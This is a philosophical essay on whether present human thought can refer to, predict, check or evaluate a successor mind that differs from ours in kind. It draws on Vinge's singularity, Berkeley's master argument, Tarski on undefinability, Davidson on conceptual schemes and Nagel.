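# Whether people can reason about a way of thinking different in kind from their own

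## The claim that present thought cannot judge its successor

A successor to human thought is a way of thinking, or a being that thinks that way, that comes after ours and differs from it in kind. It could be an enhanced person, an artificial mind or, more generally, a posthuman, meaning a descendant of present humans, biological or artificial, that technical change has made no longer human. Some writers hold that nobody can usefully reason about a successor before it exists, because the reasoning would have to use concepts that the successor abandons. The claim bears on old philosophical disputes, such as whether a language could exist that nobody could translate, and whether scientists on two sides of a revolution can compare their theories at all. It also matters in practice, because anyone who plans for such a mind, or tries to prevent it, relies on some belief about what it would be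 like.

### Vinge's singularity

The best-known modern statement of this claim comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who first met the problem while writing fiction. In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". He added that a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

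Ten years later Vinge (1993) developed the idea in *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and he listed four ways it might happen. Computers might wake up as superhuman intelligences; large networks might do so together with their users; people and machines might join so closely that the pair counted as one superhuman thinker; or biologists might improve the human brain. He called the event the Singularity, a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

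Vinge bases this claim on a comparison with animals, which he says often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. If machines come to do this faster still, he expects the new regime to be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He says he can offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, and he chooses the rise of humankind. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, also compared the Singularity to the printing press, agriculture and fire, but still judged the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom to be "perhaps" the closest match.

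The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching singularity in human affairs, by which Vinge took him to mean progress so advanced that nobody could follow it. Vinge gave a different reason for the difficulty in a 2001 interview, saying that technology would make something smarter than a human, so the creative impulse would no longer come from us. A world too complicated to follow is a familiar problem that more time or staff might solve, but it is not obvious that either would help with a thinker whose thoughts people cannot have.

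Vinge put the claim most bluntly in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), where he wrote that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He concluded that long-term thinking becomes impractical if a Singularity is coming. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains* (2025), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram started from brain size. By his count, a cat has some 100 million neurons and a human perhaps 100 billion, and humans, unlike cats, have a language that builds new meanings out of parts. He asked what 100 trillion neurons would make possible, and whether people could even imagine understanding it.

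### The claim as an argument

Vinge gives analogies and no proof. The reasoning that they suggest has three steps:

1. All judging uses the judge's own concepts and standards.
2. A successor different in kind does not fit those concepts and standards.
3. So any judgement of the successor in advance is either mistaken or empty.

The judgement that a successor will be selfish illustrates how the argument is meant to work. Selfishness presupposes selves with boundaries, one of which gains at the expense of another. Vinge imagines strongly superhuman minds that copy and merge pieces of ego, and whose self-awareness grows or shrinks to suit the problem in hand. If he is right, "selfish" does not apply to them, and the judgement is mistaken. The word could instead mean whatever in the successor plays the part that selfishness plays in us, but then the judgement is empty, because nobody knows what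 has been predicted.

Vinge argues this way about ethics. The new era, he writes, is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication between them. This is the closest he comes to the full argument. He identifies an assumption behind a set of concepts and describes a feature of the successor that would make that assumption false.

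However, the same passage raises a problem for the conclusion. To show that the ethical frame breaks, Vinge has to believe that the successor's parts will communicate at very high bandwidth, and he plainly regards this belief as neither mistaken nor empty. He then adds that certain notions of ethics would still apply, and wonders whether there might be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of their connection. "Does not fit" can therefore mean that some of our concepts fail or that all of them do. The conclusion requires that all of them fail, but the examples support only the claim that some do, so anyone defending it has to show that the rest fail too.

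The premise about judging looks almost trivial, since nobody can judge with concepts they lack. A *cognitive framework* is the set of concepts, forms of inference and standards of evidence available to a thinker at a given time. An astronomer of 1500 and an astronomer of today have much the same brain but very different frameworks, so a successor that does not fit this decade's framework might fit the next decade's. The philosopher David Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, records a related objection, that an in-principle limit on human thought presupposes a fixed set of cognitive forms. Using one's own concepts is also different from applying them directly. The phrase "a number larger than any I could count to" uses only the speaker's own concepts, yet it correctly describes numbers the speaker will never reach.

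### Differences of degree and of kind

One way of thinking is *different in kind* from another if more speed, memory or information would not be enough to get from the other to it. Vinge's essay makes a similar distinction. By weak superhumanity he means a mind like ours that runs fast. In his example, if you were locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way out over some years of your own time. If the jailers found your plan written down, they could still read it and see why it worked.

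The same is true of memory. Imagine a lawyer who holds an entire legal code in mind and notices at once that clause 40 conflicts with clause 9,000. Her colleague, using a card index, finds the same conflict by Friday, so both of them can have the same thought.

Vinge illustrates strong superhumanity by imagining a dog whose mind has been sped up enormously, and asks whether a thousand years of living like this would ever lead it to an insight that a human could have. He expects not, and it is hard to disagree. Extra memory would give the dog more remembered walks, and showing it the rules of chess would give it information it could not use. The dog therefore differs from a chess player in something other than speed, memory or information. A successor in the sense that matters here would differ from us in the same way. Animals have no language in which to reason about other minds, so it is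 disputed whether the comparison carries over to humans.

There may be nothing that fits the definition, and Vinge admits that he finds it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He gave his reason for expecting a difference in kind in an email-list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Another participant had proposed that the Singularity was only a horizon, which recedes as people approach it. Vinge replied that the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, but that the coming change would very likely be more like the one from chimpanzee to human. He agreed that a person who *became* more than human might see only a horizon. Any difference in kind would therefore be one for people who stay as they are.

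In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge described a creature whose self-aware part is no deeper than a human's but sits on top of an enormous amount of unconscious processing, as if a person had extraordinarily good intuition. Such a creature might consciously share most of our concepts, but how it reached its conclusions would be hidden from us, and perhaps from the creature as well. Whether it differs from us in kind depends on the hidden processing. If a patient person could follow that processing one step at a time, the creature differs from us only in scale, but an observer who saw only its conclusions could not tell whether this was the case.

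### Five things that judging might mean

The word "judge" in the argument covers at least five activities, and a thinker can be bad at one and good at another. *Referring* is picking out the successor, or one of its thoughts, as what one is talking about. *Grasping* is being able to think one of those thoughts oneself and use it in inference. *Predicting* is forming well-founded expectations about what the successor will do or bring about. *Checking* is finding out whether one of its results is correct. *Evaluating* is deciding whether the successor, or something it does, is good.

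A six-year-old girl whose father is filling in his tax return can refer to the return as the pile of paper on the kitchen table. She can even refer to things in it that she does not understand, such as whatever number he is going to write in the last box. But she cannot grasp much of what he is thinking, such as that a deduction lowers the income on which he pays tax, and not the tax itself.

She cannot predict the number in the last box, but she may know very well that he will leave the job until the final weekend, be short-tempered while he does it, and finish before the deadline. She can check whether he copied the total from page one correctly onto page four by comparing the digits, and she might catch a mistake he missed, but she cannot check whether the deduction is legal. She can also evaluate some of what he does. If he tells her that he made up one of the figures, she can say, correctly,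 that this was wrong, though she could not say whether the tax is fair.

The case shows only that failing to grasp something does not by itself mean failing at the other abilities. The girl already shares most of her father's framework, she can ask him questions that he will answer in words she knows, and in fifteen years she may be filling in a return of her own. Psychologists disagree about whether children reach adult concepts by gathering information or by something more radical. A believer in the three-step argument can reply that all five abilities fail together when the distance is great enough. That may be so, but it needs an argument for each ability.

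In the 1998 email debate, Hal Finney gave an example in which the two minds are much further apart. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it keeps away from large animals, including people, and it needs no better prediction than that. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a short proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence, by which he means a system smarter than any person. If somebody could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The *event horizon thesis* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, gives much the same argument in support of Vinge's claim.

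Yampolskiy denies only that anyone can predict such a system's specific actions precisely and consistently. He allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and he treats incomprehensibility as a related but separate matter. His argument also does not depend on a difference in kind. In one of his examples, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would choose at each turn but could predict that it would try to win. Chess moves are not alien to human thought, and a good player can often see afterwards what a move was for. The limit Yampolskiy describes holds between any weaker and any stronger player, so it cannot be what sets a successor to present thought apart.

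### How much the claim rules out

The claim also comes in different strengths, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people defending one and attacking another.

The weak version of the claim is that we cannot grasp the successor's thoughts now. This is modest, since nobody in 1600 could have grasped quantum mechanics, yet people with the same kind of brain grasp it today. The middle version is that the make-up of our minds would prevent us from ever grasping those thoughts without being altered, however long we studied and whoever taught us. The strong version is that we can say nothing justified about the successor at all.

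The middle version implies the weak one, but neither the middle nor the strong version implies the other. The strong version could be true and the middle one false if people could learn the successor's concepts once it was there to teach them, but had no grounds beforehand for any belief about it. Conversely, people might never be able to learn those concepts and still have grounds for beliefs about the successor, just as someone who will never follow a proof can have excellent reasons for believing the theorem if the right people have examined it. The strong version is also awkward to assert, because "it will be different in kind from us" is itself a statement about the successor. Anyone who asserts the strong version must either exempt that statement or admit to having no justification for it.

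To try to find out which of these claims Vinge believed, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people in 1998 to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Under questioning he reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible within years if progress continues, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point only compares future progress with past advances, so it could be true even if people could understand a good deal about the successor. Vinge called a claim of about this strength the mild form and thought it still very credible.

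Vinge also said that his intuition favoured what he called the strong version of the unknowability claim. Hanson had argued that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only some points that inclined him the other way, and that over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view like Hanson's had come to seem more and more plausible to him. By Vinge's own account, then, the strong claim rests on an analogy and an intuition. These give it some support, but much less than the confident phrasing of 1983 or 2007 suggests.

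Which version people accept affects what they do. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers who scolded others for trying. Vinge did not rebuke them, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition turned out to be gradual, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". That view is consistent with the middle version but hard to reconcile with the strong one, because speculation that cannot be justified even slightly would not save anyone.

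Getting from the middle version to the strong one requires a further argument that anyone who cannot grasp a thought also cannot refer to it, predict its consequences, check it or judge its value. Reference is the natural place to test this, because a person must be able to refer to a thought before they can do any of the other three.

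## Referring to thoughts one cannot have

A common objection is that the claim defeats itself. Anyone who says that a successor will have thoughts no human can think is already thinking about those thoughts, so they seem to be within human reach. In *Wittgenstein and the Paradoxes at the Limits of Language*, an interview with Adelson (2025), the logician Graham Priest finds the same problem in many philosophical traditions. Philosophers conclude that some things lie beyond language, but they talk about those things when arguing for this. Ludwig Wittgenstein, for example, held in his *Tractatus* that language can describe the world but not its own relation to the world, and then discussed that relation at length.

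But people can refer to a thought without grasping it. The phrase "the first theorem that a successor proves" refers by description, picking out a theorem by a condition it meets, whatever the theorem states. The weak and middle versions of the claim rule out only grasping such thoughts, so someone can assert either version without doing what it rules out. This answer assumes that people can refer to what they cannot conceive, but an argument by George Berkeley appears to show that they cannot.

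### Berkeley's unconceived tree

Berkeley, an eighteenth-century Irish bishop, held that nothing exists except minds and their ideas. He rested much of his case on one exchange in his *Three Dialogues* (1713), which Kearns (2021) quotes in *The Bishop's Church*. Hylas, who believes in matter, says that nothing is easier than conceiving of a tree that no mind perceives, and that he is doing so now. Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, replies that Hylas himself is conceiving of the tree, and Hylas gives in. Berkeley thought that people miss this because the mind "pays no attention to itself", in the modernised wording of *Berkeley's Master Argument*. If the argument works for trees, it should also work for a successor's thoughts, because anyone who tries to conceive of a thought that nobody can conceive is already conceiving of it.

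The standard diagnosis comes from the logician Arthur Prior, who argued in 1955 that Berkeley had confused two claims. One is that somebody conceives that there is an unconceived thing. The other is that there is a particular thing that somebody conceives to be unconceived. A librarian can be sure that her stacks contain books nobody has opened for a century without having any particular book in mind. If she opens one, it no longer qualifies, but her belief may still be true because of the others.

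Kearns also mentions a simpler mistake that Berkeley may have made. If someone is thinking of a laptop, it cannot be true that nobody is thinking of it. But Kearns can still think of his laptop *as* a thing nobody is thinking of, because what he represents need not match what he is doing.

Kearns believes a better argument is hidden in the passage. It relies on the principle that if a physical object has a property people can think of, someone could truly conceive that the object has it. If nobody ever thinks of a certain tree, then by the principle someone could truly conceive that nobody thinks of it. But whoever did so would be thinking of the tree, which would make the thought false. So either the principle is false or every tree is thought of by somebody. Kearns finds the principle plausible and warns that rejecting it merely to allow for a tree nobody thinks of begs the question against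 Berkeley.

Heylen (2023), in *Confusion in the Bishop's Church*, rejects the principle for a reason independent of the tree example. The principle implies that if something has a property, and people can conceive that something has it, then there is a particular thing they can conceive as having it. Heylen imagines that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa and that somebody correctly conceives that there is. This person need not have any particular organism on Europa in mind. Heylen grants that the example counts more directly against a claim about what people actually conceive than against one about what they could conceive. For the second claim, he uses the example of life so remote that nobody could ever be in contact with it. His reply seems right to me only for general statements, but those are what the claim about successors needs.

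A person can say that a successor will have thoughts we cannot have without giving an example of one, just as they can say that there is life on Europa without producing a specimen.

### Priest's contradiction

In *Beyond the Limits of Thought*, Priest rebuilds Berkeley's argument but draws a different conclusion, that some contradictions are true, a position called dialetheism. *The Bishop and Priest* (Dietrich, 2008) sets out the steps. Let *c* name an arbitrarily chosen unconceived thing, if there are any.

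1. If anything is unconceived, then *c* is unconceived.
2. People do conceive that something is unconceived. An ideal thinker also conceives whatever follows from this, and so conceives that *c* is unconceived.
3. Whoever conceives that *c* is a certain way thereby conceives *c*. So *c* is conceived.
4. But surely something is unconceived, in which case, by the first step, *c* is unconceived too.

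So *c* is both conceived and unconceived. In standard logic, accepting this contradiction would commit Priest to every statement, so he uses a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. He finds a similar structure in the mathematics of ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in a sequence and continue past the finite ones. The least ordinal greater than all ordinals would itself have to be an ordinal, and so would have to be greater than itself.

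The second step is the weak point because it takes the thinker from a general belief to a belief about one particular thing, which is the move Prior objected to. The name *c* makes the move look harmless, but the librarian could call an arbitrary unopened book "Bertha" and be no closer to having a book in mind. Dietrich similarly complains that *c* only points in the "general direction" of an unconceived thing. If using the name is enough for conceiving, as defenders of Priest could insist, then "conceive" means no more than "refer", and the contradiction concerns things nobody can refer to. Nothing follows about thoughts that people can refer to but cannot grasp.

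Dietrich nevertheless defends a version of the contradiction by appealing to points of view. From Hylas's point of view, the tree stands alone and unconceived, but from Philonous's, which also includes Hylas, Hylas is conceiving of it. Readers who do not already accept true contradictions may see these as two compatible descriptions. The logician Zach Weber, who does accept them, argues in *At the Limits of Thought* that some phenomena at such limits cannot be contradictory without absurdity.

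In the interview with Adelson, Priest discusses two other ways out. The philosopher Adrian Moore treats statements about the ineffable as nonsense that still conveys something. Priest answers that nonsense expresses no propositions, so it cannot be an argument that anything is ineffable. The same answer applies to anyone who defends the strong version of the claim by calling it a gesture, since a gesture gives nobody a reason to stop reasoning about successors. Bertrand Russell suggested the other way out, which is that people can use a second language, a *metalanguage*, to express what the first language cannot express about itself. Mathematics has an example in which both languages are completely precise.

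### A number that one language cannot define

One language for talking about the real numbers, the points on a continuous line, has symbols for 0, 1, addition, multiplication and "less than". It also has "and", "or", "not", "every number" and "some number". Logicians call it a *first-order* language because "every" and "some" apply only to numbers, not to sets of numbers. A formula defines a number if only that number satisfies it. For example, "x × x = 1 + 1 and 0 < x" defines the square root of 2.

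*Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory* (Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz, 2011) describes how more numbers become definable as the language grows. If the language has only "less than", no number is definable, because sliding the whole number line can move any point to any other without changing the order. With addition and multiplication, every algebraic number becomes definable, meaning every number that solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as x³ − 2 = 0. If an equation has several solutions, each can be identified by its place in the order.

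No other number becomes definable, by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. He showed that every formula of this language is equivalent to a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities without "every" or "some". When such a combination has one unknown, its solutions form finitely many isolated points and intervals, and each isolated point solves one of the equations. So if exactly one number satisfies a formula, that number is algebraic. Pi is not algebraic, so no formula of the language defines it, however long.

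A person confined to this language could still approximate pi. They could write that x lies between 3.14 and 3.15, or between 3.14159 and 3.14160, and pi would satisfy both formulas. But each interval contains other numbers, and no single formula in the language excludes them all. If the language also had a symbol for the sine function, one formula could define pi as the smallest positive number whose sine is zero.

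Expressive limits are therefore real, and this one is a small example of a difference in kind. With more speed and memory, the person could write longer formulas, but none would define pi, whereas adding one new symbol would be enough. Only people who already have a richer language can state this limit exactly, because a mathematician who proves that pi is undefinable has to name pi and talk about formulas, and neither is possible in the smaller language.

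A counting argument shows that some real numbers cannot be described in certain languages, but it does not cover every language at once. The argument is that there are only as many descriptions as counting numbers, and there are more real numbers than that, so some real numbers must have no description. Dietrich uses it to show that some things are inconceivable. Hamkins and colleagues agree that it works for any fixed structure, such as the one above. It fails when "description" means any definition in the full language of set theory, the theory in which mathematicians usually define everything else. Counting the definable numbers requires matching each number with its definition, and no formula of set theory expresses "this formula defines x" for all formulas.

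If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they have *models* (structures in which the axioms are true) where every object has a definition, including every real number. Inside such a model, the real numbers still outnumber the counting numbers, because the list that would match them up exists only outside the model. Hamkins argues in *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* (2022) that the axioms therefore cannot prove that some real numbers have no definition, since a proof would have to work in these models too, and there its conclusion is false.

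This shows that people can prove precise limits on a language they can survey from outside, but that counting alone does not give them such a proof about the whole of the language they are using. It does not show that everything is describable. A successor that could survey human language from outside might be able to prove exactly what humans cannot express, while humans had only indirect evidence that there was anything they could not express.

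### Describing a higher mind from below

Philosophers have long tried to describe minds higher than their own without claiming to share their thoughts. In the twelfth century, Moses Maimonides described God by negation in his *Guide of the Perplexed*. He held that God's "knowledge" and human "knowledge" share only the name, so accurate statements about God's nature have to say what God is not. He compared this to learning what a ship is by being told that it is not a mineral, not a plant, not flat like a door, not a sphere and not solid. After enough denials, he thought, the learner almost has the idea of a ship.

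The ship example works because the learner already knows roughly what kinds of things there are, and each denial rules some of them out. If the thing belongs to no kind the learner knows, the denials could go on forever without identifying it, but they can still prevent mistakes. Maimonides points out that people say a wall does not see, although a wall could never have sight. Saying in this sense that a successor is not selfish would mean that the scale from selfish to generous does not apply to it, so it would not imply that the successor is generous.

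Maimonides also warns about positive descriptions. He holds that someone who believes an elephant is a transparent sea creature with one leg and three wings has an idea of something that does not exist, rather than a mistaken idea of elephants. This is debatable for elephants, since the person may have learned the word from people who have seen one. But nobody has yet met a successor, so we can refer to one only by description, and a description that nothing fits refers to nothing.

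In the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, questions 54–58), written in the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas describes the knowledge of angels, which he takes to be created minds without bodies. In his account, angels have no senses, so they do not learn from things as people do, and their ideas are part of their nature. Higher angels understand more through fewer and more general ideas. Aquinas supports this by analogy with students, some of whom need every detail explained while stronger ones understand many things from a few. An angel also sees at once everything that follows from a set of premises, whereas humans reason to conclusions one step at a time.

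This method yields predictions, including some about what angels cannot do. Aquinas says that angels cannot know uncertain events with certainty, but forecast them as a doctor forecasts a patient's recovery, only better, because they know the causes better. These predictions are only as reliable as his premise that angels have no bodies. Analogy also tends to turn differences in kind into differences of degree. For example, a mind that sees all of geometry in the axioms at a glance sees theorems that a human could work through with enough time.

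In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790, §§76–77), Immanuel Kant describes human understanding as working with general concepts and depending on the senses to supply particular objects. The concept "tree", for example, does not settle how many branches any given tree has. Kant then forms the idea of an *intuitive* understanding, which would not depend on the senses in this way and would go from a whole to its parts. He claims only that the contrast with our own understanding leads to this idea and that the idea contains no contradiction, not that such a mind exists or is even possible.

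He can still draw a conclusion about it. On his account, people distinguish what is possible from what is actual because they can think of an object without being given one. A mind that could not do this would have no use for the distinction. Vinge argues in the same way about ethics. He takes a feature of human minds, their isolation from one another, and asks which concepts would fall out of use without it. David Roden has also used negative description, in writing about posthumans. The method shows which of our concepts depend on which features of our minds, but it leaves open what a different mind would have in their place.

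### Wolpert's finite strings

The self-defeat objection is especially awkward for the physicist David Wolpert. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he observes that every proof in human mathematics is a finite sequence of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and that human language has the same form. He suspects that this reflects the limits of the people who made the mathematics, and that arguments in finite strings may miss most of reality. But his essay also consists of finite strings, and he concedes that what it misses might include something that invalidates its argument.

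Wolpert's reply appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could follow, cannot prove every true arithmetical statement and cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger system can prove the first system's consistency, but not its own. Mathematicians still trust their theorems, and Wolpert argues that the mere possibility of a fact that would nullify his argument is likewise no reason to disbelieve it. He adds that physicists sit on sofas even though quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that a lion will appear beside them.

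He is right that a description can be incomplete without being wrong. A map can leave out villages and still put the rivers in the right place, so one can argue in finite strings, without contradiction, that finite strings leave things out.

The comparison helps less with Wolpert's worry that something left out might refute him. If mathematicians' axioms are true, their theorems are true as well, so any truths the system misses cannot contradict them, though Wolpert writes as if Gödel's first theorem allowed this. The second theorem is closer to his worry, since an inconsistent system would prove falsehoods. But mathematicians have reasons to trust their systems that do not come from Gödel, such as their understanding of what the axioms describe and long use without a contradiction. Wolpert needs other reasons, which he seeks in evolution and the theory of computation. The lion example does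 not provide them either. Physics makes the lion's appearance extremely improbable, but he admits that probability theory offers no such help with results like Gödel's.

The theorems are also mainly about proof, whereas Wolpert's subject is what people can conceive. Mathematicians can use a system's own symbols to write the sentence it cannot prove. Elsewhere in the essay, Wolpert himself sets Gödel's results aside because he can describe them. The undefinability of pi is a closer parallel, but proving it requires a richer language, and nobody has the richer language that Wolpert would need.

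Wolpert's reason for setting Gödel aside also fits badly with what he says about infinite proofs. Logicians have written ordinary, finite papers about systems with infinitely long sentences. He says that these papers only "point at" the infinite structures, which people still cannot conceive of in the sense of holding them directly in mind. But if describing something is enough to conceive of it, people can conceive of these structures, and if it is not enough, describing a limit does not show that people can conceive of what lies past it. Distinguishing between referring and grasping removes the difficulty, because the papers let people refer to the structures whether or not anyone can grasp them in Wolpert's sense.

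A reference to thoughts one cannot have can contain very little content. Wolpert imagines descendants who use mathematics that is now beyond us, and who can glimpse from there a further extension, two giant steps from the present. He admits that he does not really know what his own sentence means, and says that this is the point. People can describe candidates for the first step, such as proofs with infinitely many lines. The only remaining condition on the second step is that it be mathematics, and it is unclear what would make something so remote count as mathematics, or as thought at all.

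## Conceptual schemes that cannot be translated

One test of whether something very remote from us counts as thought is whether people could translate it. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended a version of this test in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He was attacking the view that different peoples or periods have different *conceptual schemes*, the systems of concepts they use to describe the world, and that what counts as real depends on the scheme. If his argument works, it makes no sense to suppose that a successor's concepts have nothing in common with ours.

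Davidson noticed that people who believe in radically different schemes usually describe them in ordinary language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that nobody could "calibrate" Hopi against English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Such differences may be large, but a single language can describe both sides. Davidson wanted to know how large the differences could be before it stopped making sense to talk about them.

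### Davidson's argument

Davidson first considers a language that we could not translate to any significant extent, and then one that we could translate only in part.

1. A conceptual scheme is a language, or a set of languages that translate into one another, so schemes differ only where translation fails.
2. To recognise a wholly untranslatable language, we would need a test for being a language that does not rely on translation.
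3. The tests on offer all amount to saying that the language is largely true.
4. We do not understand what it is for a language to be true except through translation into a language we know.
5. So we cannot make sense of a wholly untranslatable language.
6. Where translation fails only in part, no evidence can force us to say that the speakers differ from us in their concepts rather than in their beliefs.
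7. So we could never be in a position to judge that anyone's concepts are radically different from ours.

The first step reflects Davidson's view that nobody can set aside their language and still think, so nobody can compare schemes from outside all of them. For the second, he considered simply asserting that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity is not speech. He believed this, but thought that asserting it without an argument would only be laying down a rule.

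Davidson also considers a chain of translations. Saturnian might translate well enough into English, and Plutonian into Saturnian, but the small losses could add up until Plutonian does not translate into English at all. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we could doubt our translation of what they said. This reply is weaker than it looks, because if Saturnians who had listened to Plutonians kept telling us correctly when the next Plutonian ship would arrive, we would have good evidence that they were translating something.

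The third step deals with two metaphors. Believers in schemes say that a scheme *organises* reality or experience, or that it *fits* them. Davidson replies that people can organise a closet only because it contains separate things, such as shoes and shirts. A language that organised the same things that ours picks out would be much like ours. He also argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, mentions the obvious objection that a scheme might relate to the world in some third way that Davidson did not think of.

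The fourth step relies on Alfred Tarski's work on truth. Tarski held that a theory of truth for a language must yield, for each sentence of that language, a statement such as "'La nieve es blanca' is true in Spanish if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the Spanish sentence into the language of the theory. Davidson concludes that nobody can separate the idea of truth from the idea of translation.

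That conclusion seems too strong. Nobody could write a theory of this kind for a language they cannot translate, but that does not mean the language has no true sentences. A tourist who knows no Hungarian can wonder whether a Hungarian notice is true. Davidson could answer that a translation exists even though the tourist does not have it. But the tourist can wonder whether things are as the writer of the notice believed without having any view about translation.

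If the argument works, a successor's speech must be largely translatable into human language, or we have no reason to call it speech. Davidson also thinks it unlikely that we could attribute complex beliefs to anyone without translating their words. So we would have no reason to call something a mind if we could never interpret it, and the strong version of the claim, that we can say nothing justified about the successor, would have no subject.

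This result is hard to accept in the case of a being that does not think in sentences. Imagine a successor that controls the sluices on a river. It predicts where the water will go by running something like an internal scale model of the valley, but nothing in it works like a sentence and it never speaks. Davidson's method of interpretation starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true, so it cannot be applied here. Davidson could call the successor a mechanism, like a thermostat. But if it kept the towns downstream dry through storms that no engineer could have managed, people would have some reason to say that it knew where the water was going, the same kind of reason they have for saying that a dog knows where its bowl is.

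### Charity and partial failure

Few people expect a successor to share nothing with us, so Davidson's steps about partial failure of translation matter more. He begins with an example in which a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ in where the short rear mast stands, so your companion may have misjudged its position. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more probably uses the word "yawl" differently from you.

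The same problem comes up with every sentence of an unknown language. Interpreters cannot work out what speakers mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean. Davidson proposes that interpreters assume the speakers are right about most things, by the interpreters' own standards, and match the speakers' sentences with conditions that hold when the speakers accept them. He insists that this assumption, known as the *principle of charity*, is not optional, because nothing could count as a mistake until an interpreter has matched up a good many sentences.

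An interpreter who works like this will always find broad agreement. The interpreter can attribute any remaining disagreement to different beliefs or to different concepts, and Davidson thinks nothing settles which is correct. He also thinks that if we cannot make sense of schemes differing, we cannot make sense of their being the same, so he does not conclude that everyone shares one scheme. Goldberg finds this odd. He argues that if all languages translate into one another, we can contrast them with noises that are not language and say that speakers of those languages share a scheme.

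The argument so far concerns what interpreters could have evidence for. To reach a conclusion about what languages could exist, Davidson also needs the premise, which Goldberg finds in Davidson's later writing, that meaning contains nothing beyond what "an adequately equipped person can learn and observe". This is plausible if it means that every language must be learnable by somebody. But the adequately equipped people might be other successors, whose language would be public among themselves, as the premise requires, even though we could not learn it.

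Charity also guarantees agreement only on most things, and these may not include the things that matter. Two people who agree about tables, rain and the time of day agree on an enormous number of sentences. A successor might agree with us about all of these and still have a few thousand sentences that we could not interpret, including every one that explained what it was doing. Davidson allows for this when he says that we can be clear about failures of translation if they are local enough, since a failure that affects a small share of the language can still be important.

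Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, objects that Davidson looks for the wrong kind of difference between schemes. Davidson describes his opponents as measuring the distance between schemes by how many sentences one side holds true and the other false. For Wang, a scheme is whatever determines which sentences are candidates for truth, and two schemes can differ in this even if no sentence is true in one and false in the other. Wang's example is a Chinese physician who says that an excess of yin in the spleen makes it painful. A Western physician would not call this false, because she would not see what it would take for it to be true or false.

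This account better describes what it is like to meet an unfamiliar theory. But the Western physician could enrol at a college of Chinese medicine, and in a few years she would know how its practitioners decide such questions. Wang's example therefore shows that frameworks can differ greatly between people with the same kind of mind, which supports only the weak version of the claim. W. V. Quine, whose talk of schemes was one of Davidson's main targets, accepted an equally modest claim. He replied that by a very alien scheme he could just as well have meant a language that is "awkward or baffling to translate".

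### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel treats Davidson as an idealist, someone who thinks that reality depends in some way on minds. The idealism he means is the thesis that whatever exists must be something people like us could conceive of. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) sets out the argument that Nagel attributes to those who hold this thesis. To think about what we could never conceive of, we have to use very general concepts, such as existence and truth. Nagel's opponents say that these concepts cover no more than our specific concepts of the kinds of things that can exist or be true. So if something falls under even one of our general concepts, we must have, or be able to acquire, concepts for all of its properties. They conclude that the notion of a thing we could never conceive of makes no sense.

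Nagel rejects the premise that general ideas reach no further than specific ones. He imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand some truths, many of them mathematical, because they cannot learn the concepts. If one of them took up philosophy and denied that anything lies beyond the concepts of people like himself, he could use the argument above word for word, and he would be wrong. Nagel then imagines beings who are to us as we are to these people. He sees no reason why our own philosophers would be any safer in denying that such beings could understand things we cannot.

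The truths that the nine-year-old philosopher misses would exist even if nobody put them into sentences, so Nagel's reply also applies to the river-keeper. The river-keeper might know something about the valley that we could never conceive of, and our word "something" would still apply to what it knows.

Edward complains that this only explains why people find the premise hard to believe. Nagel's opponents know they are departing from common sense, and they think they have reasons to. Davidson's reason was Tarski's account of truth, which Nagel never discusses. Edward compares Nagel to someone who argues against determinism merely by explaining why people find it natural to believe in free will.

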